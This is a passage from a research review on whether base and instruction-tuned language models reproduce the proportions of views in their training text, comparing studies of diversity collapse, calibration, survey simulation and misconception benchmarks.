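West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. They asked each model for a random integer from 0 to 10 until they had 1,500 valid answers. On a standard measure, the tuned models' answers were roughly ten times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers, or more. Meta's own tuned version usually answered 7.

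Seven was also the base models' most common answer, though by a much smaller margin. People asked for a random number favour 7 too, so a base model that matched human writing would not choose every number equally often. The experiment therefore shows how much tuning exaggerated a preference, but not how well the base model matched its training text.

A game of hide and seek gives a more direct measure. The model chose one of seven hiding places, and its opponent, which had access to the model's probabilities, always searched the most likely one. The model's rate of losing is therefore the average probability it gave to the most likely place. If it had given all seven places equal probability, it would have lost 14% of the time.

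| 70-billion-parameter version | Average probability of the favourite place |
|---|---|
| Base | 25% |
| Instruction tuning only (Tülu) | 47% |
| DPO (Tülu) | 65% |
| Full Tülu recipe | 67% |
| Meta's tuned version | 69% |

### Different wordings or different views?

*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen3-14B on disputed claims, using the first 200 TruthfulQA questions. Liu sampled ten answers to each question from each model and grouped similar answers into clusters. The base model averaged 9.26 clusters per question and the tuned model 3.58. All ten answers fell into one cluster on 1% of questions for the base model and 28.5% for the tuned model.

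These clusters group answers by wording. The method compares the pairs of adjacent letters in two answers and merges the answers if they share at least 40% of all the pairs that occur in either. "Antiperspirants cause breast cancer" and "antiperspirants do not cause breast cancer" overlap by 82%, so the method would put this claim and its denial in the same cluster. "There is no evidence" and "that is a myth" overlap by only 15%, so they would count as different answers. A base model's 9.26 clusters could therefore be about nine wordings of a single view.

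The number of clusters also depends heavily on answer length. On 50 questions, the tuned model averaged 3.0 clusters when Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens and 8.3 at 200. Longer answers have more room for different wording, so the increase is unlikely to mean that the model's views became nearly three times as varied.

Liu also grouped the tuned model's answers by meaning, using sentence embeddings, vectors like those in Cox and colleagues' paraphrase test. On the full set of 790 questions, the answers formed a single cluster for 79% of questions, compared with 40% when grouped by letters. For example, all ten answers about swallowing watermelon seeds said the seeds pass harmlessly through the body. These results are good evidence that the tuned model repeats itself, but Liu's main comparison with the base model uses only the letter-based method. The drop from 9.26 to 3.58 therefore doesn't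 measure how far tuning moved the share of answers that support a view.

A drop in embedding distance between answers also doesn't show that a model expresses fewer views. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that one tuned OLMo 3 model's answers to value-laden questions had become 78% less varied by embedding distance. Yet by a second measure, of logical conflict, the answers still contradicted each other on balance. The researchers couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected several real positions or incoherence. Measuring a shift in prevalence requires sorting the answers from before and after tuning by stance.

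### Calibration in six pairs of models

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models with their tuned versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark covering 57 subjects. They also ran the tuned models with the base models' plain prompt instead of the chat format. The table gives the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points, over all four options of each question.

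| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

Calibration got worse in every pair, by 15.8 points on average, which agrees with the damage Nakkiran and colleagues found after DPO. Prompting the tuned models like base models, without the chat format, recovered only about a sixth of the loss. Tuning raised accuracy by only a few points, so most of the added confidence was unjustified.

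No single correction will work for all tuned models, because Llama 3.1 70B lost about 5 points in chat format and Gemma 3 4B lost 36. These figures compare models with an answer key, so they don't measure how much tuning exaggerates majorities in the training text.

### Which stage of training causes the loss

Several studies followed open models through each stage of training. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. Parikh then gave the same prompts to saved versions from each stage of three training pipelines and recorded how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. Karouzos and colleagues used embedding distance to measure how much responses varied in meaning on 15 tasks, and Liu counted letter-based clusters on TruthfulQA.

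| Model and measure | Base | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, matches the favourite | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B, matches the favourite | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B, matches the favourite | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think, variety of meaning | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct, variety of meaning | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
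| Zephyr 7B, clusters out of 10 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.0 | No such stage |
| Tülu 3 8B, clusters out of 10 | 9.5 | 9.0 | Not measured separately | 9.3 |

Instruction tuning causes the largest single change in most rows. This is surprising because the mathematics of collapse is about the later stages. Liu attributes the collapse to DPO, based on the share of questions where all ten answers fell into one cluster. That share rose from 1.5% to 4% at the DPO stage in Zephyr, but reached only 0.5% in Tülu 3. In Zephyr, instruction tuning and DPO reduced the average number of clusters by about the same amount.

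Some of the variety in the base column is irrelevant text, because a base model sometimes fails to answer the question. Part of the change at instruction tuning therefore comes from the model learning to answer.

The training data matters as much as the method. OLMo 3's Think and Instruct versions go through the same types of stages. The Think version lost 62% of its variety during instruction tuning, where its data came from only two other models. The Instruct version started from that narrowed model, regained some variety after training on a broader set of replies, then lost more at the DPO stage. OLMo 3 models that skipped instruction tuning and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% of the base model's variety. Most of those runs rewarded correct mathematics or code, so the reward did little to favor one opinion over another.

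Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues looked at correct answers alone on one set of programming tasks, only 38% of the drop in variety remained. Removing wrong answers helps most users, but someone estimating how common a misconception is needs to measure those answers.

### What instruction tuning does to a split

Instruction tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it trains a model to match the proportions in the example replies instead of those on the web. If every example of a question has the same reply, the model should give that reply a probability of 100%. The replies were written or chosen to be good answers, so there is no reason to expect them to preserve the proportions of views found online.

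Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested how much a few examples can affect a model's output. They first tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 general examples, plus 30 metaphors on unrelated topics to teach the format, and asked it for metaphors about time, hope and three other topics. The model already favoured one image for most topics, such as a river for time.

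They then added one metaphor for each topic they were testing. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common image, the share stayed between 1% and 12%. When it used an odd image, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't use that image at all. The model began to use the sandwich metaphor only after they added five to seven copies of it.

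A little instruction tuning therefore seems to exaggerate the base model's existing tendencies, while more tuning can create new ones. Developers probably include many careful replies on health and politics in the tuning data, so new tendencies may be common for the claims that a prevalence study would ask about.

*Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) describes a related pattern in random-choice tasks. A base model gave very different distributions after different openings. After instruction tuning, the distributions for all openings became nearly identical and closely matched one the base model had already produced for a single opening. DPO then concentrated probability on the peaks of that distribution. If this holds for opinions, instruction tuning acts a little like permanently choosing one kind of source for the model. A tuned model whose answers hardly change between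 forum style and encyclopedia style has lost the differences between sources that a careful estimate needs, so its stability is not evidence that the estimate is reliable.

### When the lean keeps its direction

Tuning often changes the size of a preference without reversing it, as with the number 7 and OLMo2's political leanings. Parikh tested this by comparing the probabilities of about six popular answers in each category, rather than by sampling. The base models ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% before and after instruction tuning, but the favourite's average share of the probability rose from 44% to 58%.

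A tuned model can probably still identify the more common view on a question about trees, since nobody trains a model to prefer oak to maple. It is much less reliable when the trainers care about the answer. In the formula, the order reverses when the reward gap in favour of the minority answer, divided by $\beta$, exceeds the logarithm of the base odds. At $\beta$ = 0.1, a 60/40 split reverses if just over 51% of raters prefer the minority answer, and a 90/10 split reverses if about 55.5% do.

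Dierking and colleagues produced such reversals by training GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 on everyday dilemmas that set one cultural value against another, such as individual choice against loyalty to the group. Every training example favoured the same side. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including those about areas of life absent from the training. The training worked for both sides of all six values, even when the starting model leaned the other way.

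Tuning is likely to reverse a model's answers on popular misconceptions, because developers want true answers. A tuned model that answers "no" to the antiperspirant question is doing what its trainers wanted, and it would probably do so whether 43% or 90% of the web pages supported "yes". A tuned model's estimates are therefore least reliable on questions whose common answer is false, which is a problem when the estimates are used to choose such questions for a test.

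It is also unclear how the favourites relate to the training text. The panel's favourite was the most frequent answer in general text in only 14 of Parikh's 96 categories. For example, "potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but the panel hardly ever named it as a vegetable. Fortier and colleagues also found that corpus frequency alone didn't predict which answers would dominate. But neither result is strong evidence against frequency matching, which concerns how often writers give an answer in a similar context. People write about potatoes mostly in recipes, and may still think of carrots first when they need an example of a vegetable.

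### Setting the share to a chosen value

A follow-up to the ChatDoctor experiments gives the clearest demonstration that later training can override what a model learned from its corpus. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, wanted to stop outsiders from estimating confidential facts about training data. They fine-tuned copies of Llama-1 on data with the same three proportions of female patients as before (30%, 50% and 70%), then trained each copy further so that about half of the patients in its output would be female, whatever the share in its fine-tuning data.

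One method was DPO, tested with between 50 and 500 pairs of outputs. The version with a female patient was preferred when the model produced too few female patients, and the other version when it produced too many. The other method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares a group of sampled outputs. It rewarded outputs with whichever sex was under-represented and stopped once the share was close to the target.

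| Further training | Average error of the estimate | Average distance from the 50% target | Quality of medical answers (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 points | 14.3 points | 0.841 |
| DPO | 17.4 points | 4.3 points | 0.842 |
| GRPO | 13.6 points | 3.5 points | 0.841 |

After the extra training, sampling from the model was no more accurate than always guessing 50%, which would have been off by about 13 points. The quality of the model's medical answers hardly changed, so ordinary use would not have revealed the problem.

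The original share could still be partly recovered after further training. With four new prompts, the average error was 11.7 points after DPO and 7.6 after GRPO, compared with 4.2 without further training. The method based on telltale words, which takes more computing, also did better than simple sampling, with errors of 6.9 points after DPO and 8.2 after GRPO. An outsider with enough computing power and some knowledge of the training data could therefore still learn something about the original share.

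Huang and colleagues set the share on purpose, but a developer could do so unintentionally. A policy of giving balanced answers on politics pushes estimates towards 50%, and one of giving evidence-based medical advice pushes the estimate for "yes, antiperspirants cause cancer" towards zero.

### Asking a tuned model for the original proportions

Telling a tuned model to answer in the proportions found on the web may not remove these distortions. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) shows that this kind of instruction can fail even when the prompt states the right proportions. A small tuned Qwen2.5 model, asked to flip a coin described as landing heads 0.5% of the time, gave heads a probability of 68%. The model could state most such distributions correctly but couldn't sample from them, and larger models did no better. The best fix that required no training removed only 19%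 of the error. Special training brought heads down to 4%, which is another example of training moving a share towards a chosen target.

Asking for the less common view has problems too. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so the request mostly replaced one common answer with another. In Dierking and colleagues' experiments, the models also became worse at taking the opposing side when told to, and often could no longer recognise which answer belonged to that side. Instructions such as "answer as a wellness blogger would" may therefore work worst on the topics where training was most one-sided.

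### Are current base models still clean?

Using the base model may not fully solve this problem, because "base" no longer always means a model trained only on ordinary text. Many developers add a stage called midtraining near the end of pretraining, using a smaller and more selective set of data. For example, Karouzos and colleagues describe how OLMo 3's base model was trained on 6 trillion tokens and then on a special mix of 100 billion.

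The late mix is under 2% of the total, but it comes last in training, so it may have more influence than its size suggests. Suppose 43% of the relevant text in the main corpus supports a claim and all the relevant text in the late mix denies it. If all text had equal influence, the supporting share would fall to about 42%. If the late mix had a fifth of the influence, it would fall to 34%. The late mix's actual influence is unclear and probably differs between topics.

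Some late-stage training data resembles instruction-tuning data. *MiST* (2026), a midtraining recipe for cybersecurity models, uses synthetic paraphrases, educational rewrites, short questions and answers, conversations, and dialogues between invented characters. Such data exposes a base model to an assistant's style of answer, and often to an assistant's opinions, before any instruction tuning. Training data can also include chatbot text by accident, through web pages written since late 2022.

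Developers check their data for contamination, but usually for copies of test questions. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) looked for runs of ten words shared with benchmarks. It found 735 flagged documents per billion tokens in web text that a model had rewritten and 841 in the original, so the rewritten text is slightly cleaner by that measure. But the check can't detect whether the rewriting model softened or omitted a dubious health claim, and those changes would affect a prevalence estimate.

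Published corpora don't fully establish what a model was trained on either. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of English and French models, points out that outsiders can hardly verify that an open model was trained on the data its developer lists, because repeating the training would cost too much.

Evidence on whether base models have picked up habits from chatbot text is mixed. The base models in the calibration comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and most were still well calibrated. When asked about 200 times to pick a word, the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never answered "serendipity", the most common answer from the 105-model panel. After instruction tuning, 14% of its answers were "serendipity", so that habit, at least, had not reached the base model. But Fortier and colleagues found that some prompts alone can make a base model converge on a few answers, much as a tuned model does.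 The cause could be chatbot text in the pretraining data or preferences in human writing. Either way, a prompt for a prevalence estimate should not read like a conversation with an assistant.

The best check would be to run the same prompts on saved versions of the model from before and after midtraining, if the developer has published both. If the probability of "yes" falls from 43% to 30%, the later version's answers reflect the midtraining data as well as the web text.

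### Which base models are available

Researchers can download many base models, but only some have a published corpus. *Uncovering the Tells* (2026), a study of how to detect training data, lists eleven base models with published corpora, from the first four families in this table. The rest appear in the comparisons above.

| Base model | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 410 million to 12 billion | The Pile |
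| GPT-Neo | 125 million to 2.7 billion | The Pile |
| RWKV-4 | 430 million to 14 billion | The Pile |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma |
| OLMo 3 and 3.1 | 7 and 32 billion | Published, with a late-stage mix |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 and 70 billion | Not published |
| Qwen3 | 4, 14 and 30 billion | Not published |
| Gemma 3 | 4 and 27 billion | Not published |

Parikh also tested the base version of a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

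The models trained on the Pile are the safest from contamination. That corpus dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, so it can't contain ChatGPT's answers. But these models are small, and their training text doesn't cover later debates. Newer models are more capable and probably learned more about obscure topics, but it is harder to rule out that their late-stage data influenced the estimate. Running both kinds on the same claim takes little compute, and if their estimates differ by much, the researcher can check whether the text changed or only the training.

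Tuned versions exist for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo and for two of the Pythia models. For these models, a researcher could count the training documents on each side of a claim, measure the base model's split, and then measure how far each later training stage shifts that split. None of the comparisons above includes all three measurements for the same claims.

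## Checks against opinion surveys and questions with known answers

Most published tests compare models' answers with opinion surveys or answer keys instead of a corpus, because these are far easier to obtain.

### What a survey can test

Let $m$ be the model's estimate for a view, $t$ its share of the text and $s$ its share in a survey. Then

$$m - s = (m - t) + (t - s)$$

The first bracket is the model's error as a measure of the text, and the second is the difference between what people write and what they tell a pollster. Comparing the model with a survey gives only the sum of the two. In the antiperspirant example, a base model that matched Dolma perfectly would give 43%, which is 27 points above the survey's 16%, even though it measured the text correctly. A model that gave 16% would match the survey but understate the view's share of the text by 27 points. Only a corpus count can separate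 the two brackets, so the Supreme Court study is especially useful, despite its tuned models, because it has both corpus counts and a poll on the same cases.

Surveys are more useful for comparing two versions of one model. If a base model and its tuned version share a pretraining corpus, $t$ and $s$ are the same for both, so any change in the gap comes from the later training.

### Nine models and 1,498 Pew questions

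In the founding study, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 US polls by Pew Research to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models and five were tuned, but the developers published too little to rule out some tuning in one of the four. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave each option letter, left out the "refused" option and rescaled the rest to add up to one.

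They compared each result with the public's answers using the 1-Wasserstein distance. On a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all", this is the smallest average number of steps that answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. With $N$ options, the score for a question is

$$1 - \frac{\text{distance}}{N - 1}$$

and 1 is a perfect match. The table gives average scores for one base model and one tuned model against five groups of Americans.

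| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Moderate | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Liberal | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.78 | 0.71 |

The base models were closest to moderate, lower-income, Protestant and Catholic respondents. Santurkar and colleagues suggest this is because they all learned from similar snapshots of the internet. OpenAI's tuned models were closer to liberal, educated and well-paid people, while AI21's tuned model still resembled the base models. All nine models were a poor match for people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers. Describing a group in the prompt usually improved the match a little but didn't remove the differences between groups.

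Text-davinci-003 typically put over 99% of its probability on one option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, roughly what a survey of Democrats would show if they all gave the most common Democratic answer.

The base models score higher than the tuned models, but much of their apparent agreement with the public could come from spreading their probability across the options rather than from knowing anyone's opinions. Their answers to lettered questions come out nearly even when averaged over option orders. Suppose the public splits 40/30/20/10 over four options. A model that ignores the question and gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while one that puts everything on the first option scores 0.67. These invented cases are close to the real scores of the base and tuned models, respectively. A group whose own answers are more evenly spread would look better represented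 by the base models for the same reason. All 60 groups in the study were closer to the general public than any model was.

### Later work on simulated survey answers

Researchers have since built many systems that use models in place of survey respondents. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) combined 20 datasets of human answers and tested 45 models. A model scores 100 if its distribution of answers matches people's exactly, and 0 if it is no closer than an even split across the answer options. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and the best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9, while ten models scored below zero.

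However, Hu and colleagues tested the two kinds of model differently. They measured the probabilities that base models gave to the option letters, but asked tuned models to state percentages in words. A tuned model can state an accurate percentage because its training text included the results of similar polls, so a high score is weak evidence of how common a view is in that text.

Across 13 pairs of models, tuning helped most where people largely agreed and hurt where they were most divided. The switch came at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a two-option question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the narrowing that preference training causes. That is probably part of the explanation, but a base model that always gave an even split would show the same advantage on divided questions. The top five models, all tuned, did very badly on questions about conspiracy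 theories, often worse than an even split. This may be because developers train models away from such beliefs.

Many studies simulate one person at a time. The prompt describes a respondent, the model picks an answer, and the researcher pools the answers of many simulated people. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, did this for 10,000 respondent-question pairs from the World Values Survey in twelve countries. The table compares the standard deviation of the simulated answers with that of real people's answers.

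| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Spread (people = 1) | Exact answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% |
| After instruction tuning | 0.59 | 51.2% |
| After DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.60 | 50.6% |

Instruction tuning halved the spread and hardly improved accuracy. Of all sixteen models tested, the base model also had the lowest Wasserstein distance from the human answers, though its lead over the next few was well within the margin of error. Always giving the most common answer to each question would have been right 52.6% of the time, more often than any of these four models. Training a tuned model further on survey data raised accuracy to 57.9%, but the spread fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.11 for Nigeria.

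Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 repeats for 57% of the person-question pairs they tested. On 100 Pew questions, 46% of the pooled answers would have had to change to match the public. When they asked GPT-4o for the public's percentages instead, the share fell to 22%. This predicts a poll much better, but it estimates $s$, not $t$. Asking directly for the make-up of the training text failed in the ChatDoctor experiments.

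Jang and colleagues also have cleaner evidence of tuning's effect. They asked base and tuned models to draw answers from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the share of answers that would have to change to match it. Tuning raised this error from 19% to 34% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 20% to 45% in Mistral 7B and from 20% to 54% in Qwen2.5 7B. When they applied only a fraction of tuning's weight changes to a base model, the error grew with the fraction. Extra pretraining on code did not increase the error.

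*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a preregistered test from November 2026, compared simulated answers with a real survey of 22 main questions. As in the corpus comparisons, the simulated answers ranked the questions fairly well but gave the wrong shares. The simulated and real averages had a correlation of 0.71. The variance within a question was 0.06 on average, against 0.10 among people, and a statistical test found that the two distributions differed on 20 of the 22 questions. Fine-tuning on survey data raised the variance to 0.09 but didn't improve the ranking, and the distributions still differed on at least 21 questions.

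### Narrow answers from ordinary predictors

Language models and their tuning may not account for all of this narrowing. Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* by including ordinary statistical predictors. They used a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. Each predictor used a person's demographic details and answers to 28 questions to predict that person's answers to 14 others, except the logistic regression, which used only the demographic details.

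| Predictor | Spread (people = 1) | Exact answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 0.38 | 47.0% |
| Random forest | 0.72 | 58.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.67 | 47.6% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.84 | 52.1% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.85 | 51.3% |

A random forest combines many decision trees and has no preference training, yet its answers varied less than those of two of the three language models. This is because if 70% of people with a certain profile favour a party, the best single guess for each of them is that party, so the pooled guesses show 100% support. The less information a predictor has about people, the more often it gives the most common answer, as the logistic regression did.

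The comparison slightly favors the language models, because Ku and colleagues put the population's answer shares in the prompt. Still, it shows that narrow simulated answers don't prove that tuning did damage. Ziaei's main results don't prove it either, since the models always gave their single most likely answer, although that doesn't explain the drop from 1.22 to 0.59 within one family. A prevalence estimate uses the full probabilities, so it avoids the narrowing that comes from taking only the most likely answer, but not the narrowing in text-davinci-003, where the probabilities themselves had collapsed.

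### Models trained on one outlet's news

Survey answers are better evidence about text when the researcher knows what the respondents read. In *Language Models Trained on Media Diets Can Predict Public Opinion*, Chu, Andreas and colleagues (2023) started with BERT, a 2018 model that fills in missing words and was trained only on Wikipedia and books. They trained copies of it further, each on a week of coronavirus news (about 380 articles) from CNN, Fox News, the New York Times or NPR. Each copy then filled in blanks such as "requiring most businesses to close is ___". They compared the probabilities of "necessary" and "unnecessary" with the answers of Americans who named that outlet as their main source of news.

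| Method | Correlation with the audience's answers |
|---|---|
| BERT with no news training | 0.27 |
| Counts of three-word phrases in the news | 0.24 |
| BERT trained on the outlet, single words | 0.19 |
| BERT trained on the outlet, synonyms added up | 0.46 |

Training on the right outlet improved predictions, but only when Chu and colleagues added up the probabilities of synonyms such as "required" and "compulsory". This is good practical evidence for summing over different wordings of the same answer. Predictions were also better for audiences that followed the news closely.

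The method did poorly on a second survey, about the economy, with an overall correlation of 0.10. The correlation was 0.38 for the national economy's past performance and negative for changes in people's own finances. This makes sense, because people learn about the national economy from the news and about their own finances from their bank statements. A view's share of the text can be a fair guide to public opinion when people form that opinion by reading, but it can be useless when they form it some other way.

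These correlations don't test frequency matching, because the scores were ratios to the original BERT's probabilities, not shares, and nobody counted how often each view appeared in the articles. Chu and colleagues looked up the ten training sentences closest to "the coronavirus outbreak is a minor threat", and more of them agreed with it in the Fox articles than in CNN's, in line with the models' answers. People also choose outlets that suit their opinions, so the correlations don't show that the news changed anyone's mind.

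### Misconceptions as a test of imitation

Some questions with known answers also have a wrong answer that many people believe. If a model gives that wrong answer a high probability, and neither gaps in the model's knowledge nor odd wording can explain it, that answer probably appeared often in the training text.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tested models for imitative falsehoods, which are false answers with a high likelihood in the training distribution. The best model at the time, the largest GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with web access. Larger models were generally less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 described a mirror, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. A later review, *Inverse Scaling* (2023), classed the trend as unwanted imitation of training text.

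*TruthfulQA* offered three checks on this explanation:

- GPT-Neo and GPT-J showed the same trend, although nobody had chosen the questions to be hard for them. The largest was 17% less truthful than one sixty times smaller.
- Changing one to three words turned each question into ordinary trivia with the same form. Larger models did better on these, so the sentence structure wasn't the problem.
- Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the scores.

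Given the checks, imitation is the most likely explanation for many of the errors. But a model can imitate a superstition that only 30% of pages assert, if the prompt makes that kind of page more likely or if the denials vary in wording. The multiple-choice version computed its score from the likelihoods of whole reference sentences, so the length and phrasing of those sentences also affected the score.

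Recent base models don't fit the old pattern neatly. Wen and colleagues showed Llama 3 base models a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was true. Even with a carefully optimised prompt, accuracy was often no better than guessing. A model that reliably endorsed popular errors would have scored worse than guessing on those errors, so this looks more like a failure to do the task. The 70-billion-parameter model did as well with labels from Internal Coherence Maximization, the group's label-free method, as with the correct labels. It therefore had a good deal of information about which answers were right that its answers to plain questions didn't reveal.

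The result can also depend on when the developer saved the model. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested many saved versions of OLMo 3 from the main stage of pretraining. In one test, they gave the models obviously true and false statements, labelled as such, and then asked about surprising truths and common misconceptions. During training, the models' answers switched back and forth between what is true and what sounds true. In a related arithmetic test, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 82% after 2.21 trillion.

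The training text was in random order, so the share of pages asserting each misconception stayed about the same throughout and can't explain the switches. Wen, Wu and colleagues suggest that general and superficial ways of solving a task compete for limited space in the model, and that recent data can change which one it uses. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones. Averaging the weights of five saved versions reduced the switching but didn't eliminate it.

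These prompts contained labelled examples that set a task, and scores on ten ordinary benchmarks were stable. An estimate from a plain sentence may be stable too, but nobody seems to have checked. Running the same prompts on three or four neighbouring saved versions would test this and take little compute.

### Why a true answer is hard to interpret

Suppose a base model gives the true answer to a disputed question 75% of the time. There are at least three possible reasons.

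1. Most of the text gives the true answer.
2. Most of the text is wrong, but the prompt resembles an expert source, and most expert sources are right.
3. Most of the text is wrong, and the model worked out the answer from other things it had learned.

The 75% figure is a good estimate of prevalence only in the first case. In the second, it is a fair estimate for expert sources but a bad one for the whole corpus. In the third, it doesn't measure any part of the text. We can't tell which case applies from the answer alone or from a benchmark score. This is an identification problem because several different causes can produce the same observation.

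The earlier example of forums and textbooks shows how to tell them apart. In that example, 80% of forum posts and 20% of textbooks asserted a view, which came to 74% of all the text. If that view is false, the true answer appears in 20% of forum posts, 80% of textbooks and 26% of all the text.

| Reason for the 75% | Count of the true answer in the corpus | Probability after a forum-style prompt | Effect of a larger model |
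|---|---|---|---|
| Common in the text | About 75% | Close to the forums' own count | Settles near the count |
| Prompt resembles a textbook | 26% | Falls to about 20% | Separates the two sources more clearly |
| Worked out from other knowledge | 26% | Stays well above 20% | Moves further from the count, towards the truth |

The corpus count separates the first reason from the other two, and the change of framing separates the second from the third. Model size is the weakest of the three comparisons because larger models are usually better at learning frequencies, recognising sources and drawing inferences, and any of these could explain an improvement. Size is most informative when the true answer is rare in every kind of source, because more accurate imitation should then make larger models less truthful, as in 2021, while inference should make them more truthful. The comparison needs several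 saved versions of each size of model, since versions saved close together in training can give opposite answers.

More than one of these reasons can apply at once. Krestnikov's models gave right answers extra probability over random errors but hardly any over consistent ones, so models probably do some inference, but less for a myth that everyone tells in the same way. The success of label-free methods on *TruthfulQA* is also inconclusive, because the model may have learned which answers are true or only which answers sound like a fact-checking site.

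### Choosing questions for label-free methods

A label-free method that only finds the more common answer can still get a high score. If a test has 900 questions on which the true answer is more common and 100 on which a false answer is, a method that always picks the more common answer scores 90%.

| Method | True answer more common | False answer more common | All 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
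| Finds the truth 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Always gives the more common answer | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Only the separate scores for the two groups tell the methods apart.

Canavan and colleagues showed that the worry is realistic by building datasets in which another feature competes with truth. In one, each school mathematics problem came with a right and a wrong solution, and the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by over ten percentage points. Adding stray punctuation to one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing its tense by less than two. The researchers think the methods pick up whatever feature is most salient to the model, and that agreement with a person is more salient than punctuation.

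Another dataset contained political claims from a fact-checking site, with separate labels for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt was about which claims were accurate, nearly all the methods sorted them better by leaning than by accuracy, including methods trained on easy questions with correct labels. The only exception was a type of method that combined many separate predictors.

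None of the paper's datasets tests human beliefs directly. A set of questions sorted by prevalence would fill that gap:

1. Start with questions that have a settled answer and a well-known wrong one.
2. Estimate the wrong answer's share for each question from a base model, using several prompts.
3. Keep the questions whose whole interval lies above 50% or below it, and drop the rest.
4. Count documents in an open corpus for a random sample of both groups.
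5. Mix the groups in equal numbers, run the label-free method on the mixture and report its accuracy for each group.

The mixing in step 5 matters because some label-free methods only divide statements into two piles and leave the researcher to decide which pile is "true". Canavan and colleagues chose whichever labelling scored better. With that choice, a method that sorted perfectly by popularity would score 100% on a test made up entirely of popular errors, because the unpopular answers would all be the true ones. On an equal mixture, it would get one group right and the other wrong, whichever pile was labelled true.

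### Using one model to choose and take the test

Estimating prevalence with the same model that will later be tested makes the argument circular, even though its training text is the text in question. The estimate reflects the model's own errors as well as the text's proportions, so choosing questions with a high estimate for the wrong answer also selects for those errors. If the label-free method then fails, it may be tracking human beliefs, or it may be repeating one of the model's own errors, which the selection favored. The selection also excludes every question on which the model reached the right answer despite the text. A truth-finding method would have the best chance of succeeding on those questions.

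*TruthfulQA* has a mild form of this problem. It tried its first questions on GPT-3 and removed those the model consistently answered correctly, which left 437. It then added 380 questions that were written with the experience of the first batch but not tried on the model. GPT-3's low score is therefore partly a result of this selection, and the other models' scores are better evidence.

Even with an unrelated model, many questions will be wrongly flagged as having a popular false answer if such questions are in the minority. Suppose the false answer is the more common one for 200 of 1,000 questions, and the estimate falls on the correct side of 50% for 85% of questions. It will flag 170 of the 200, plus 120 of the other 800, so about 41% of the flagged questions would be wrongly flagged. If a second model with the same accuracy and independent errors had to agree, about 145 correctly flagged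 questions and 18 wrongly flagged ones would remain, which lowers the wrongly flagged share to 11%.

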